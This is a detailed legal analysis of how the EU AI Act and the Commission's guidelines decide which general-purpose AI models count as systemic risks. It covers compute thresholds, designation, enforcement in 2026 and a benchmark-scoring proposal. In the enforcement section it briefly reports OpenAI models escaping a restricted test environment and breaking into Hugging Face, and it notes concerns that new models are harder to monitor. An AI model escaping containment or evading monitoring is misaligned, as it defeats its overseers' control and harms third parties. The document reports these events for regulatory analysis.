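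The study gives its authors' opinion, which the Commission has not adopted. It makes a good case that reach creates a different kind of risk from frontier capability. That difference also makes reach an awkward ground for classification, because Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues say that an ordinary model can spread bias. They also acknowledge that if reach counted, more providers would have to comply and the AI Office would need expertise in social effects as well as in weapons and security. They found that the four main risks in the third draft of the Code of Practice all came from frontier capabilities, although duties such as documenting risk assessments could cover bias too.

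A model's reach doesn't help settle whether the Act compares general or dangerous capabilities. If 12,000 businesses had registered to use Model A, the presumption in point (f) would apply to it. If Model B had 200 customers, points (f) and (g) would not support classifying it as a systemic risk, even if one of those customers were planning an attack.

### What "equivalent" adds

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities in Article 51(1)(a).

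"Equivalent" capabilities could be the same capabilities shown by other evidence. If a provider has published no scores, for example, or the usual tests don't suit a model that produces video, the Commission could infer from the model's size, training and range of tasks that it is among the most advanced. On this reading, the wording adds a means of proof without changing the standard.

"Impact" must add more than that, because point (a) concerns only capabilities. The safest interpretation is that it refers to reach. Apart from the term "high-impact capabilities" in point (d), the Annex XIII criteria mention impact only in point (f), which, like Recital 111, refers to impact on the internal market due to reach. On this interpretation, the Commission could designate a popular model that is somewhat less capable than the leading ones. A wider interpretation would include any effect as serious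 as those a leading model could cause, such as the disruption of a power grid.

This matters for Model B, which trails the leaders by 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but completes the whole network attack. If high-impact capabilities mean broad ability, the Commission can classify B as a systemic risk only by designating it. The Commission could argue that B's attack skills are equivalent to the leaders' because they produce the same result in the same test, and that its potential impact on public security is equivalent too. It could add that the second half of Article 51(1)(b) would be nearly pointless if a model had to satisfy point (a) first.

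B's provider could reasonably reply that B has fewer skills than the leaders, and that equivalence concerns their capabilities as a whole. It could also reasonably rely on the definition of systemic risk. Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", and by definition a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If B's attack skills are not high-impact capabilities, the danger they create is not a systemic risk, however great it is. The Commission would have to answer that Article 51(1)(b) extends the category to equivalent capabilities and impacts, and that the definition must be read with that extension in mind.

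The Commission's answer seems better, since the provider's second argument would make the word "impact" meaningless even for widely used models. But the decision would be open to challenge, because most of the annex would count against B or be neutral, and the Commission would be relying almost entirely on point (e).

Recital 111 may make designation a little easier. It describes designation as a way to reach models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. That threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while the leading models have improved, so a model can resemble those just above it and still be well behind the leaders. But the article itself refers to high-impact capabilities, and it prevails over the recital if the two conflict.

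### The scientific panel's alert

The Scientific Panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". *Article 90* allows this when the panel suspects that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions in Article 51. Under *Article 18* of the Commission's 2025 implementing regulation on the panel, an alert needs a simple majority of members, which is at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled.

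An alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons and identify the provider's point of contact. To gather those facts, the panel can ask the Commission to require documents or information from a provider (*Recital 163*). After receiving an alert, the Commission informs the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but does not have to.

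The first ground concerns the danger a model poses. The model does not have to be among the most advanced, or even close, and the ground does not use the term "systemic risk". Since the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, the panel could raise an alert about a mediocre model if it had good reason to think criminals were using it against hospitals. The drafting is a little inconsistent, because the alert must name the provider of the model "with systemic risk", which implies that the model has already been classified. But Recital 163 treats the two grounds as separate, which suggests that the panel can also raise an alert about a model the Commission has not yet classified.

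After such an alert, the Commission must decide on designation using criteria that mostly concern capability and scale. Suppose criminals have used Model B to shut down hospital networks in two member states. The attacks are strong evidence of risk, but past incidents are not an Annex XIII criterion. The Commission can use them under point (e), as evidence of what the model can do with the tools available to it. This works well enough for B, whose attack skills are exceptional. But if the attackers had succeeded mainly because the hospitals ran outdated software, and almost any model would have sufficed, the Commission would have little reason under the annex to designate the model, even though the risk would be just as concrete.

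Article 52(4) links designation to alerts based on a concrete risk, while Article 51(1)(b) mentions qualified alerts in general. The difference has little practical effect, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative after either kind of alert. But it suggests that the drafters expected evidence of danger to start the process, even though they gave the Commission few criteria for assessing it.

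### Changing the criteria

The Commission can narrow this gap without new legislation, because Article 52(4) lets it amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". The Digital Omnibus restated this power in July 2026 on the same terms as the power to change the compute threshold, so Parliament or the Council can block an amendment.

A delegated act could state that evaluations under point (e) include tests of cyberattack and weapons assistance, or set the missing thresholds for each modality under point (d). Both changes would be fairly safe from legal challenge, since they specify criteria that already exist. Adding a new criterion, such as a record of serious incidents, would invite a challenge, because a provider could argue that this goes beyond "updating" and that delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law. Amending the annex would affect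 only designation, not the definition of high-impact capabilities, though a court might find it hard to ignore an annex that expressly mentioned cyberattack.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note, seen in early 2026 by the regulatory news service MLex, that lists planned secondary legislation under the Act. An act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models came first. The review of the compute threshold was also a priority, but work on the systemic-risk criteria was among the "de-prioritised" items, and it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption in 2026. A press account of an internal list is thin evidence of what the Commission will eventually do. The order also has an obvious practical explanation, because the threshold affects every large developer, whereas the annex matters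 only when the Commission considers designating a particular model.

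## How does the Commission apply the test?

Most models enter the upper tier through the compute presumption rather than by designation. Section 2.3 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how the Commission handles these models. Paragraph numbers differ between copies of the guidelines, so section numbers are a safer reference. The official text is available in 24 languages on the Commission's page for the guidelines.

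### Notifying before the model exists

In section 2.3.2, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. Providers have to reserve chips well in advance, so they can know whether the total will exceed 10^25 FLOP. If it will, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, even though the model may be months from completion. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total, even after release. Suppose a provider plans a pre-training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to use another 4 × 10^24 on synthetic data and fine-tuning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission.

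The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures (for example, 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and explain how the provider calculated it. The Commission does not require benchmark scores at this point. Providers submit the documents through EU SEND, a confidential filing platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission interprets the notification duty more narrowly than the Act's wording. Article 52(1), in the European Commission's online text, requires notification of any model that has high-impact capabilities, however they come to light. In two footnotes to its guidelines, the Commission takes the view that, until it adopts a delegated act on thresholds or benchmarks, the duty arises only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when a model that already has high-impact capabilities undergoes a sufficiently large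 modification.

Model A was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but it scores within a point of the leaders on GPQA Diamond, so on the broad reading it has high-impact capabilities. Under section 2.3.1 of the guidelines, a provider's duties begin as soon as its model has such capabilities. Model A's provider could therefore owe the full set of duties for a model it does not have to report, though a cautious provider would contact the AI Office anyway.

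If the Commission learned about Model A, it could designate the model, and the legal basis would determine when the provider's duties start. When a provider breaches its duty to notify, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1). The duties then run from the day the model met the condition, and the provider can also be fined. When the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4) using the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start only once it informs the provider. On the Commission's own reading of the duty to notify, Model A's provider has breached nothing, so Article 52(4) fits better.

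### Arguing that the model is not among the most advanced

In section 2.3.3, the Commission distinguishes two arguments that a provider can submit with its notification. The provider can deny that its model has high-impact capabilities, or accept that the model has them but argue that it still poses no systemic risk.

The Commission discusses the first line in some detail. By the Act's definition, a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present a systemic risk, so the provider only has to show that its model does not match the most advanced models. It should supply what it knows about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If training has not finished, it can submit forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis. In such an analysis, a developer trains smaller versions of a model, plots their scores against compute and extends the curve.

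The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to submit other information that may bear on capability:

- the model's architecture, number of parameters and input and output types;
- the number of training examples, and how the developer selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the tools the model is expected to use, and its context length, which is how much text it can handle at once.

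Nearly all of this is evidence of general ability, and much of it overlaps with Annex XIII. The Commission does not ask for a virology exam, a simulated network attack or any other test of dangerous capabilities. Expected tool use is the closest to evidence of such capabilities, since a model that can run commands is more useful to an attacker, but tool use also makes a model more useful for ordinary work.

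The Commission then considers how strongly the model's compute suggests that it is among the most advanced, including how far the total exceeds the threshold. It also considers anything else that affects capability, again including benchmark scores. It treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", and refers to a "level of capabilities" that rises over time. The Act compares capabilities, in the plural, but here the Commission seems to compare whole models on a single scale. That fits the broad reading better than the hazard reading. But the Commission does not explain how to combine scores in law, coding and mathematics into one level, or how far behind the leaders a model must be to no longer count as one of the most advanced.

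One phrase in the guidelines favours the hazard reading. The Commission expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". If only a model's rank counted, changes in risk would not matter. This support is weak because the Commission gives no method for taking those changes into account.

The provider bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word that does not appear in Article 52(2). A provider with a borderline case should therefore expect to lose. For example, a forecast that put the model two points behind the leaders, with an error margin of four points, would not show that the model was less advanced.

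The guidelines leave some doubt about whether a model is compared with the leading models at the time of notification or when it is finished. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in January, when the leading models score 80% on a test, and forecasts a score of 78% for a model it will finish in October. If the leading models score 90% by October, the new model would nearly match January's leaders but trail October's by twelve points. The Commission says it assesses whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which points to January. The Act's definition also points to January, because it refers to recorded capabilities, and nobody in January can have recorded what October's models can do.

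This makes it harder for the provider to rebut the presumption, and the provider may not be able to try again later. Article 52(2) lets the provider submit arguments with its notification, but reassessment under Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). Section 2.3 describes no procedure for a model that entered the upper tier through the compute presumption and later fell behind, even though the standard rises as the field advances.

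Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. A rejection confirms that the provider has had the extra duties since the model first met the condition. An acceptance ends them only from the day the Commission informs the provider, and it has limits:

- The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.
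- The Commission can reverse the decision if the provider's information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading.
- It can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

### Arguing that a leading model poses no systemic risk

The Act allows the second line of argument, and the Commission acknowledges that models with high-impact capabilities may in some cases pose no systemic risk. But it gives no example of such a model and does not describe what evidence would persuade it. Its only guidance is that it will not accept the argument that the provider has reduced the risk through safeguards, or plans to do so. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duties under Article 55.

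This rule makes practical sense because, if safeguards could take a model out of the upper tier, its provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them. The provider could then weaken them, and although it would have to notify the Commission again, the risk would already have returned. The drawback is that a model with excellent safeguards gets the same classification as one with none.

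It is hard to think of an argument that would succeed. The provider would have to concede that its model matches the most advanced models and then rule out every systemic risk, including large-scale disinformation and loss of control, without relying on safeguards. Even a leading image generator that cannot write text, and so could not plan a cyberattack, could produce convincing fake photographs on a large scale. Its provider would do better to argue that it is not among the most advanced models.

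Filtered training data is harder to classify. Suppose a provider removes virology papers from its training data, and the model then performs poorly on questions about viruses. The provider could describe the filtering as a mitigation, which would not count, or as a fact about the model's capabilities. The Commission lists data curation among the information relevant to the first line of argument, so the provider has some basis for calling it a fact about capabilities. That description would also be more accurate if the model really lacked the knowledge, whereas a refusal leaves the knowledge in the model.

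Even then, filtering would help the provider only a little. If its model matched the leaders on everything except virology, the Commission would probably still regard it as one of the most advanced. Under the hazard reading, the weak virology score would matter more, but the provider would also have to show that the model was weak in cyberattack and the other dangerous capabilities.

### A model that trails on general benchmarks

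Suppose a European company plans to train Model C with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% above the threshold. Using a scaling analysis, the company forecasts that the model will score 75% on GPQA Diamond, 20 points behind the leading models, with similar gaps on coding and mathematics tests. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of estimating the training compute, and attaches its forecasts and a description of the model.

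The first line of argument is meant for cases like this. The compute total is only slightly above the threshold, and the forecast scores are far behind, by much more than any plausible measurement error. The Commission should accept the arguments if the forecasts are sound. Until it does, the company has to comply with the duties that apply during training, such as assessing systemic risks. If C later scores 90%, the facts will have changed substantially and the company must notify the Commission again.

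The same scores would be less persuasive if C had used 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The Commission would want to know why so much compute had produced so little capability. A faulty data set might have spoiled most of the run, for example, but the company would have to prove it.

Now suppose an early version of C completes 29 of the 30 steps in the simulated network attack, almost as many as the leaders. The Commission does not specifically request such results, but it expects the provider to supply the information it has about the model's capabilities, and an attack exercise measures a capability. If the company left the result out, the Commission could reverse its acceptance because the information was incomplete.

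The guidelines do not settle what the Commission should do with the result. It could accept the provider's arguments, because C is clearly not among the most advanced models overall, and then consider designating C under Annex XIII. Or it could reject them, because the provider has not shown that C lacks high-impact capabilities when C nearly matches the leading models on one of them. The Commission can reject them because the burden of proof is on the provider, but doing so fits poorly with the guidelines' approach of ranking whole models.

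If C acquired its attack skills through fine-tuning after the acceptance, its general scores might barely change. Because the decision was based on those scores, the company could argue that the facts behind it were still the same. The Commission can reduce this risk by stating in each acceptance decision that it also relies on the model's limited ability in areas such as cyberattack.

### One model under two names

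A company can also sell a single model as two products. One is open to the public and has filters that block requests for attack code, while the other has fewer restrictions and goes only to approved customers, such as security firms. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The provider cannot treat the public product as a separate, safer model outside the upper tier. In section 2.2 of its guidelines, the Commission regards everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, both before and after release, so one classification covers both products, whatever their names. Even if they were separate models, the filters on the public version would be mitigations, which do not count. The Commission has separate rules for other companies that modify the model.

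Restricting access doesn't change the classification either, because the guidelines exclude mitigations and make no exception for release decisions. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* interprets Anthropic's earlier decision to limit Claude Mythos to vetted partners as a mitigation of the kind that the Code of Practice recommends. Recital 111 allows tests to take account of how a provider will release its model, so a provider might argue that limited access reduces the risk, but a vetted customer can still leak its access or misuse the model.

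The two products require different work from the provider, which has to show that its filters keep the public product's risks acceptable and that its checks on customers do the same for the restricted one. The provider should also test the model without filters, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

### The missing benchmarks

In section 2.3.1, the Commission says that delegated acts will further specify the tools and methods for measuring high-impact capabilities. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have adopted any under Article 51(3). The Commission's text of the article, as amended to 27 July 2026, still names no benchmark.

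A delegated act on benchmarks would change the evidence that providers submit, and it could also create a new trigger for notification, because the Commission ties the duty to notify to the thresholds and benchmarks it has adopted. If the act set the trigger at 90% on GPQA Diamond, only A's provider would have to notify the Commission, whereas a trigger of 25 steps of the network attack would apply only to B's. The Commission could also include both benchmarks, and either score would then be enough.

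The Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to develop practical methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks, and their work informed the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025). Their reports, which include one on compute thresholds and another on categorising general-purpose models, have no legal force.

Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designation, so outsiders cannot check which models it classifies as systemic risks. A list would be useful evidence of what the Commission compares, particularly if it included a model that was strong at cyberattack but weak elsewhere, or left out one that had crossed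 the compute threshold.

### The ageing threshold

The dispute in 2026 has been about the compute threshold rather than benchmarks. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably cross the 2023 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis, a review was among the Commission's priorities in February.

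The argument for raising the threshold is that a presumption should pick out the models it is meant to identify. As ordinary models cross 10^25 FLOP, more of them will be far behind the leading models, as Model C is. Each provider then has to prepare arguments to rebut the presumption, and the Commission has to examine them, although Article 52(2) treats a successful rebuttal as an exception.

However, Bertuzzi notes that the EU has to balance adaptation against legal predictability, because companies plan large training runs well in advance and need to know which rules will apply. If the threshold is too low, the affected providers have a strong incentive to submit evidence and correct the mistake, whereas if it is too high, the Commission has to find the missed models itself and designate them. Model B, which can complete the whole network attack, already falls below 10^25 FLOP. A threshold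 of 10^26 would also miss similar models trained with twelve times as much compute.

A higher threshold would therefore make the choice of benchmarks matter more, because the Commission would need another way to find capable models below it. If the Commission raised the threshold and added general benchmarks, it would catch models like A, but to catch models like B it would have to add tests of dangerous capabilities or use its power to designate.

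### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", the European Commission's term for talks in which the Office's staff clarify questions with providers and assess their practices. It reserves its formal powers for when these talks are not enough.

The Commission first used those powers on 29 August 2026, when, according to the legal news site Mondaq, it sent two sets of formal requests for information. The first concerned safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second, on copyright, went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and Mondaq puts their number at more than 30. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish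 news report from October, that the safety requests went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports more than 30 companies in total, which fits her account better.

The safety requests are indirect evidence of how the Commission classifies models. Article 91 lets it demand information about compliance with Articles 53 and 55, and Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems to regard the ten or so companies that received requests as providers of such models. Virkkunen described them as having the most advanced models, which matches the Act's definition but does not show whether the Commission relied on compute, general scores or something else. The Commission has not published a full list of recipients,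 although Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

The requests also show that dangerous capabilities become central once a model is in the upper tier. Virkkunen said that current risks are mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons could become a concern. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these requests concerns whether a model belongs in the upper tier.

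In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The guidelines add to the uncertainty, since the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training and expects notification before training is complete. A company can more easily invoke the exemption if it tests a model and never sells it in the EU than if it releases the model a month later.

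In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, three civil society groups that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties rest on "providers' self-declarations" and that the EU should be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results. Their criticism applies to classification because a provider estimates its own compute and, if it contests the presumption, forecasts its own scores. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the *New York Times* report.

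On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who should qualify as an evaluator, what access evaluators need and what they may publish. The workshop is about assessing risks from models already in the upper tier, and the call proposes no benchmarks for deciding which models belong there.

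## How would a comparison on general benchmarks work?

The Commission's guidelines leave open how to combine scores on different tests into one level of capability. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), by three of the outside experts who advised the Joint Research Centre, offers one method. It combines a model's scores on several standard tests into one number, and the model counts as having high-impact capabilities if that number reaches a reference model's. The proposal is the experts' own, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted it.

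### The tests

The experts propose a basket of six tests, all of which use text or code:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are multiple-choice exams in academic subjects.
- MATH level 5 is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval consists of short programming exercises.
- In SWE-bench Verified, the model repairs faults in real software projects. The full set has 500 tasks, and the experts suggest using 50 of them to save money.
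- In MLE-bench, the model does the work of a machine-learning engineer. The experts suggest a smaller "lite" version.

In SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools. The provider should give it at least a command line, a way to run Python and an editing tool.

The regulator would need rules for choosing tests, because it would have to replace the ones in this basket over time. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest including only tests that the field generally accepts, for example because more than 100 other papers have cited them or because developers use them to compare leading models. A test should measure general capabilities, or at least a skill that the rest of the basket lacks, which excludes tests of specific failures or propensities, such as how often a model invents facts or agrees to harmful requests. A test should also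 be public and require no more than roughly $1,000 in fees and three days' work by one skilled person. Finally, they would exclude saturated tests, meaning those on which the three most capable models have come within one percentage point of the maximum score.

These rules would not automatically exclude a test of dangerous capabilities. A virology exam, for example, measures what a model can do and adds a skill that the six tests barely cover. The requirement to publish is a bigger obstacle, since detailed questions about handling viruses could help an attacker. The experts allow the regulator to keep some questions hidden, but mainly to catch developers who train on the public ones.

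### Turning several scores into one

The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). A scaling law is a relationship between compute and performance. Training a series of models to find one is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues instead collected the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer has trained in the same way at different sizes.

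They then applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements in a few numbers. On a graph with one axis for each test and one point for each model, the points form a long, thin cloud if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. The method finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component, and a model's position along it gives a single score. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

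In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the differences between models, and the first three for about 97%. They interpret the first component as general capability, since it is a weighted average of all the tests. Within each family, a model's position S on this component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

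The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues see this as an advantage of their approach because a benchmark score, unlike a FLOP count, reflects the quality of the training data.

To illustrate the method, they ran four of their six tests on 33 models, leaving out the two agent tests. They standardised the scores on each test by subtracting the average and dividing by the typical spread, so that a test on which scores vary widely would not dominate. Then they calculated the first principal component and simplified the result to one formula:

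Score = 2.60 M + 3.27 G + 2.30 L + 1.98 H − 5.25

Here M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. An average model among the 33 gets a total of zero, and a model that answers everything correctly gets 4.90. Once the scores are standardised, the four tests carry almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each. GPQA Diamond has the largest coefficient, so one extra point on it adds more to the total than a point on any other test. Its coefficient is largest because its scores vary least, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 20 or more on the others.

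### Two models through the formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the reference model. The table compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released the same year.

| Test | Coefficient | GPT-4o score | GPT-4o contribution | Llama score | Llama contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
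| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 0.51 |

With unrounded coefficients, the totals are 0.993 and 0.523. The Llama model falls below the line, so by this test it does not have high-impact capabilities. The two models score almost the same on MMLU-Pro, and more than half of the gap comes from GPQA Diamond, where the Llama model answered about 16 fewer of the 198 questions correctly.

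The compute presumption gives the opposite answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The figure comes from Meta, and a check in Epoch's data table, *Compute-intensive models*, gives about the same number (6 operations × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion training tokens). Meta would therefore have to rebut the presumption, and a score from an official formula would be useful evidence.

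### Choosing the reference model

The formula ranks models but does not determine where to draw the line. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk. They chose GPT-4o arbitrarily, based on the models available in February 2025, and wrote that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice.

The choice of reference model greatly affects how many models reach the line. Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's total. If the line were at 2.79, the total of o1-preview (an early version of o1), only o1-preview itself and the newer o3-mini would reach it.

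The experts recommend placing the line between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. The regulator has to decide which models are the most advanced before it can use this formula, which then sorts new models consistently. The regulator could look for a natural gap in the ranking, but scores near GPT-4o are close together. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is only 0.05 below it. The widest gaps near the top, of about 0.43 and 0.44, come after o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

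Suppose the leading models score 95% on all four tests, while model A scores 94% and model B scores 70%. Their totals are 4.39, 4.29 and 1.86. If the regulator used a leading model as the reference, A would fall short by 0.10, even though it is practically as good. The regulator would need to allow a margin or choose a slightly weaker reference model. If it kept GPT-4o as the reference, B would easily pass despite being 25 points behind the leaders on every test. B's ability to complete the whole network attack would not count in either case, because the basket does not test it.

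### The three-step screen

Running the agent tests costs more than setting an exam, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing models in steps and stopping early when a model is clearly too weak:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5. The minimum scores are 40% and 45% respectively.
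3. The provider runs the remaining tests and calculates the total.

The percentages are only illustrations, but they would have worked well on the experts' own data. Nineteen of the 33 models fall short on MMLU-Pro and three more at the next step, which leaves 11 for the expensive tests. None of the 22 eliminated models would have reached GPT-4o's total.

The wording of the second step needs to be clearer. The experts exclude a model with scores "lower than 40% and 45% respectively", which could mean that the model must fail either test or both. Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond and 45.2% on MATH level 5, so it fails the first and barely passes the second. It ends up below the line either way, but a provider in a closer case would have reason to dispute the wording in court.

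### How well the method held up

Across the 33 models, the first component accounted for 69% of the differences in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. The 69% is lower than the 80% Ruan and colleagues found, perhaps because this analysis used only four tests and some of its data were faulty.

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on particular tests or models. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models and equals 1 when two rankings order all the pairs the same way. Removing any one test gave values between 0.91 and 0.93. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a value of 0.91 means that about 23 pairs changed order. Removing two tests gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. Calculating the formula from only three randomly chosen models still gave an average of 0.81.

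This is good evidence that the method separates strong models from weak ones, which is easy when the models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, but weaker evidence that it classifies models correctly near the threshold. Mistral Large beat GPT-4o by eight points on MATH level 5 but did slightly worse on the other three tests. If the coefficients stayed the same, dropping any one of those three would put Mistral Large above GPT-4o and reverse its classification. The overall ranking would hardly change, but Mistral would have several more legal duties.

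The experts also describe their table as a proof of concept with known faults. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, came 31st with a total of −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, came fifth. Other entries look just as doubtful. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 1.5% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give about 25%. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly scored 73% on MATH level 5, compared with GPT-4o's 48%.

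If a provider had reported DeepSeek-R1's score of 49.9% on MMLU-Pro to the AI Office, the screen would have cleared the model at the first step because of a token limit unrelated to its ability. The experts therefore want the regulator to prescribe how to run each test. The model should get no worked examples, reason step by step before answering, and take GPQA Diamond three times, with its scores averaged. The regulator could also supply the software.

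### Is one number enough?

More recent studies with better data also find that a single component explains most of the differences between models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the differences across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models and ten tests from the same leaderboard. Epoch AI compared how 17 tests from a separate collection rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds (0.68) as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

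A single number still loses some information. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on four tests of paid professional work from their scores on the other tests. A simple average explained 77% of the differences and a method with three factors explained 81%, but the average did better when he used a different type of statistical model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component of borderline significance, which seemed to describe models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and perhaps mathematics. A developer that concentrates on one kind of skill could produce a model like that, and the model's total score would understate its strongest skill.

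The meaning of the main component is also debatable. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models and argues that this component is largely a proxy for model size. He also objects that principal component analysis treats measurement error as real differences in ability. His method, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on unseen tests slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhu found that the main factor in his data closely follows the models' release dates.

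These objections are serious for a psychologist who wants to know what intelligence consists of. They matter less for Article 3(64), where the question is which models are the most advanced, and larger and newer models usually are. But if the score mostly reflects size, it will often agree with the compute presumption and add little to it. It would be most useful for exceptions, such as an efficient model below 10^25 FLOP or a disappointing one above it.

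### Keeping the basket up to date

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the tests, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. As the threshold rises, some models would lose their classification.

The experts proposed some tests even though they thought leading models had plausibly saturated HumanEval by May 2025 and were close to saturating MMLU-Pro. Their rule would not have removed HumanEval, because the three best models in their table scored 97%, 95% and 94%, all more than one point below the maximum. A test with a few wrong answers in its key may never meet the rule for removal, so the experts let the regulator lower the maximum when it finds such errors.

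A regulator that had included the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have needed to replace it within about a year. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84%. Leading models had also seen some of the tasks during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability properly, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed".

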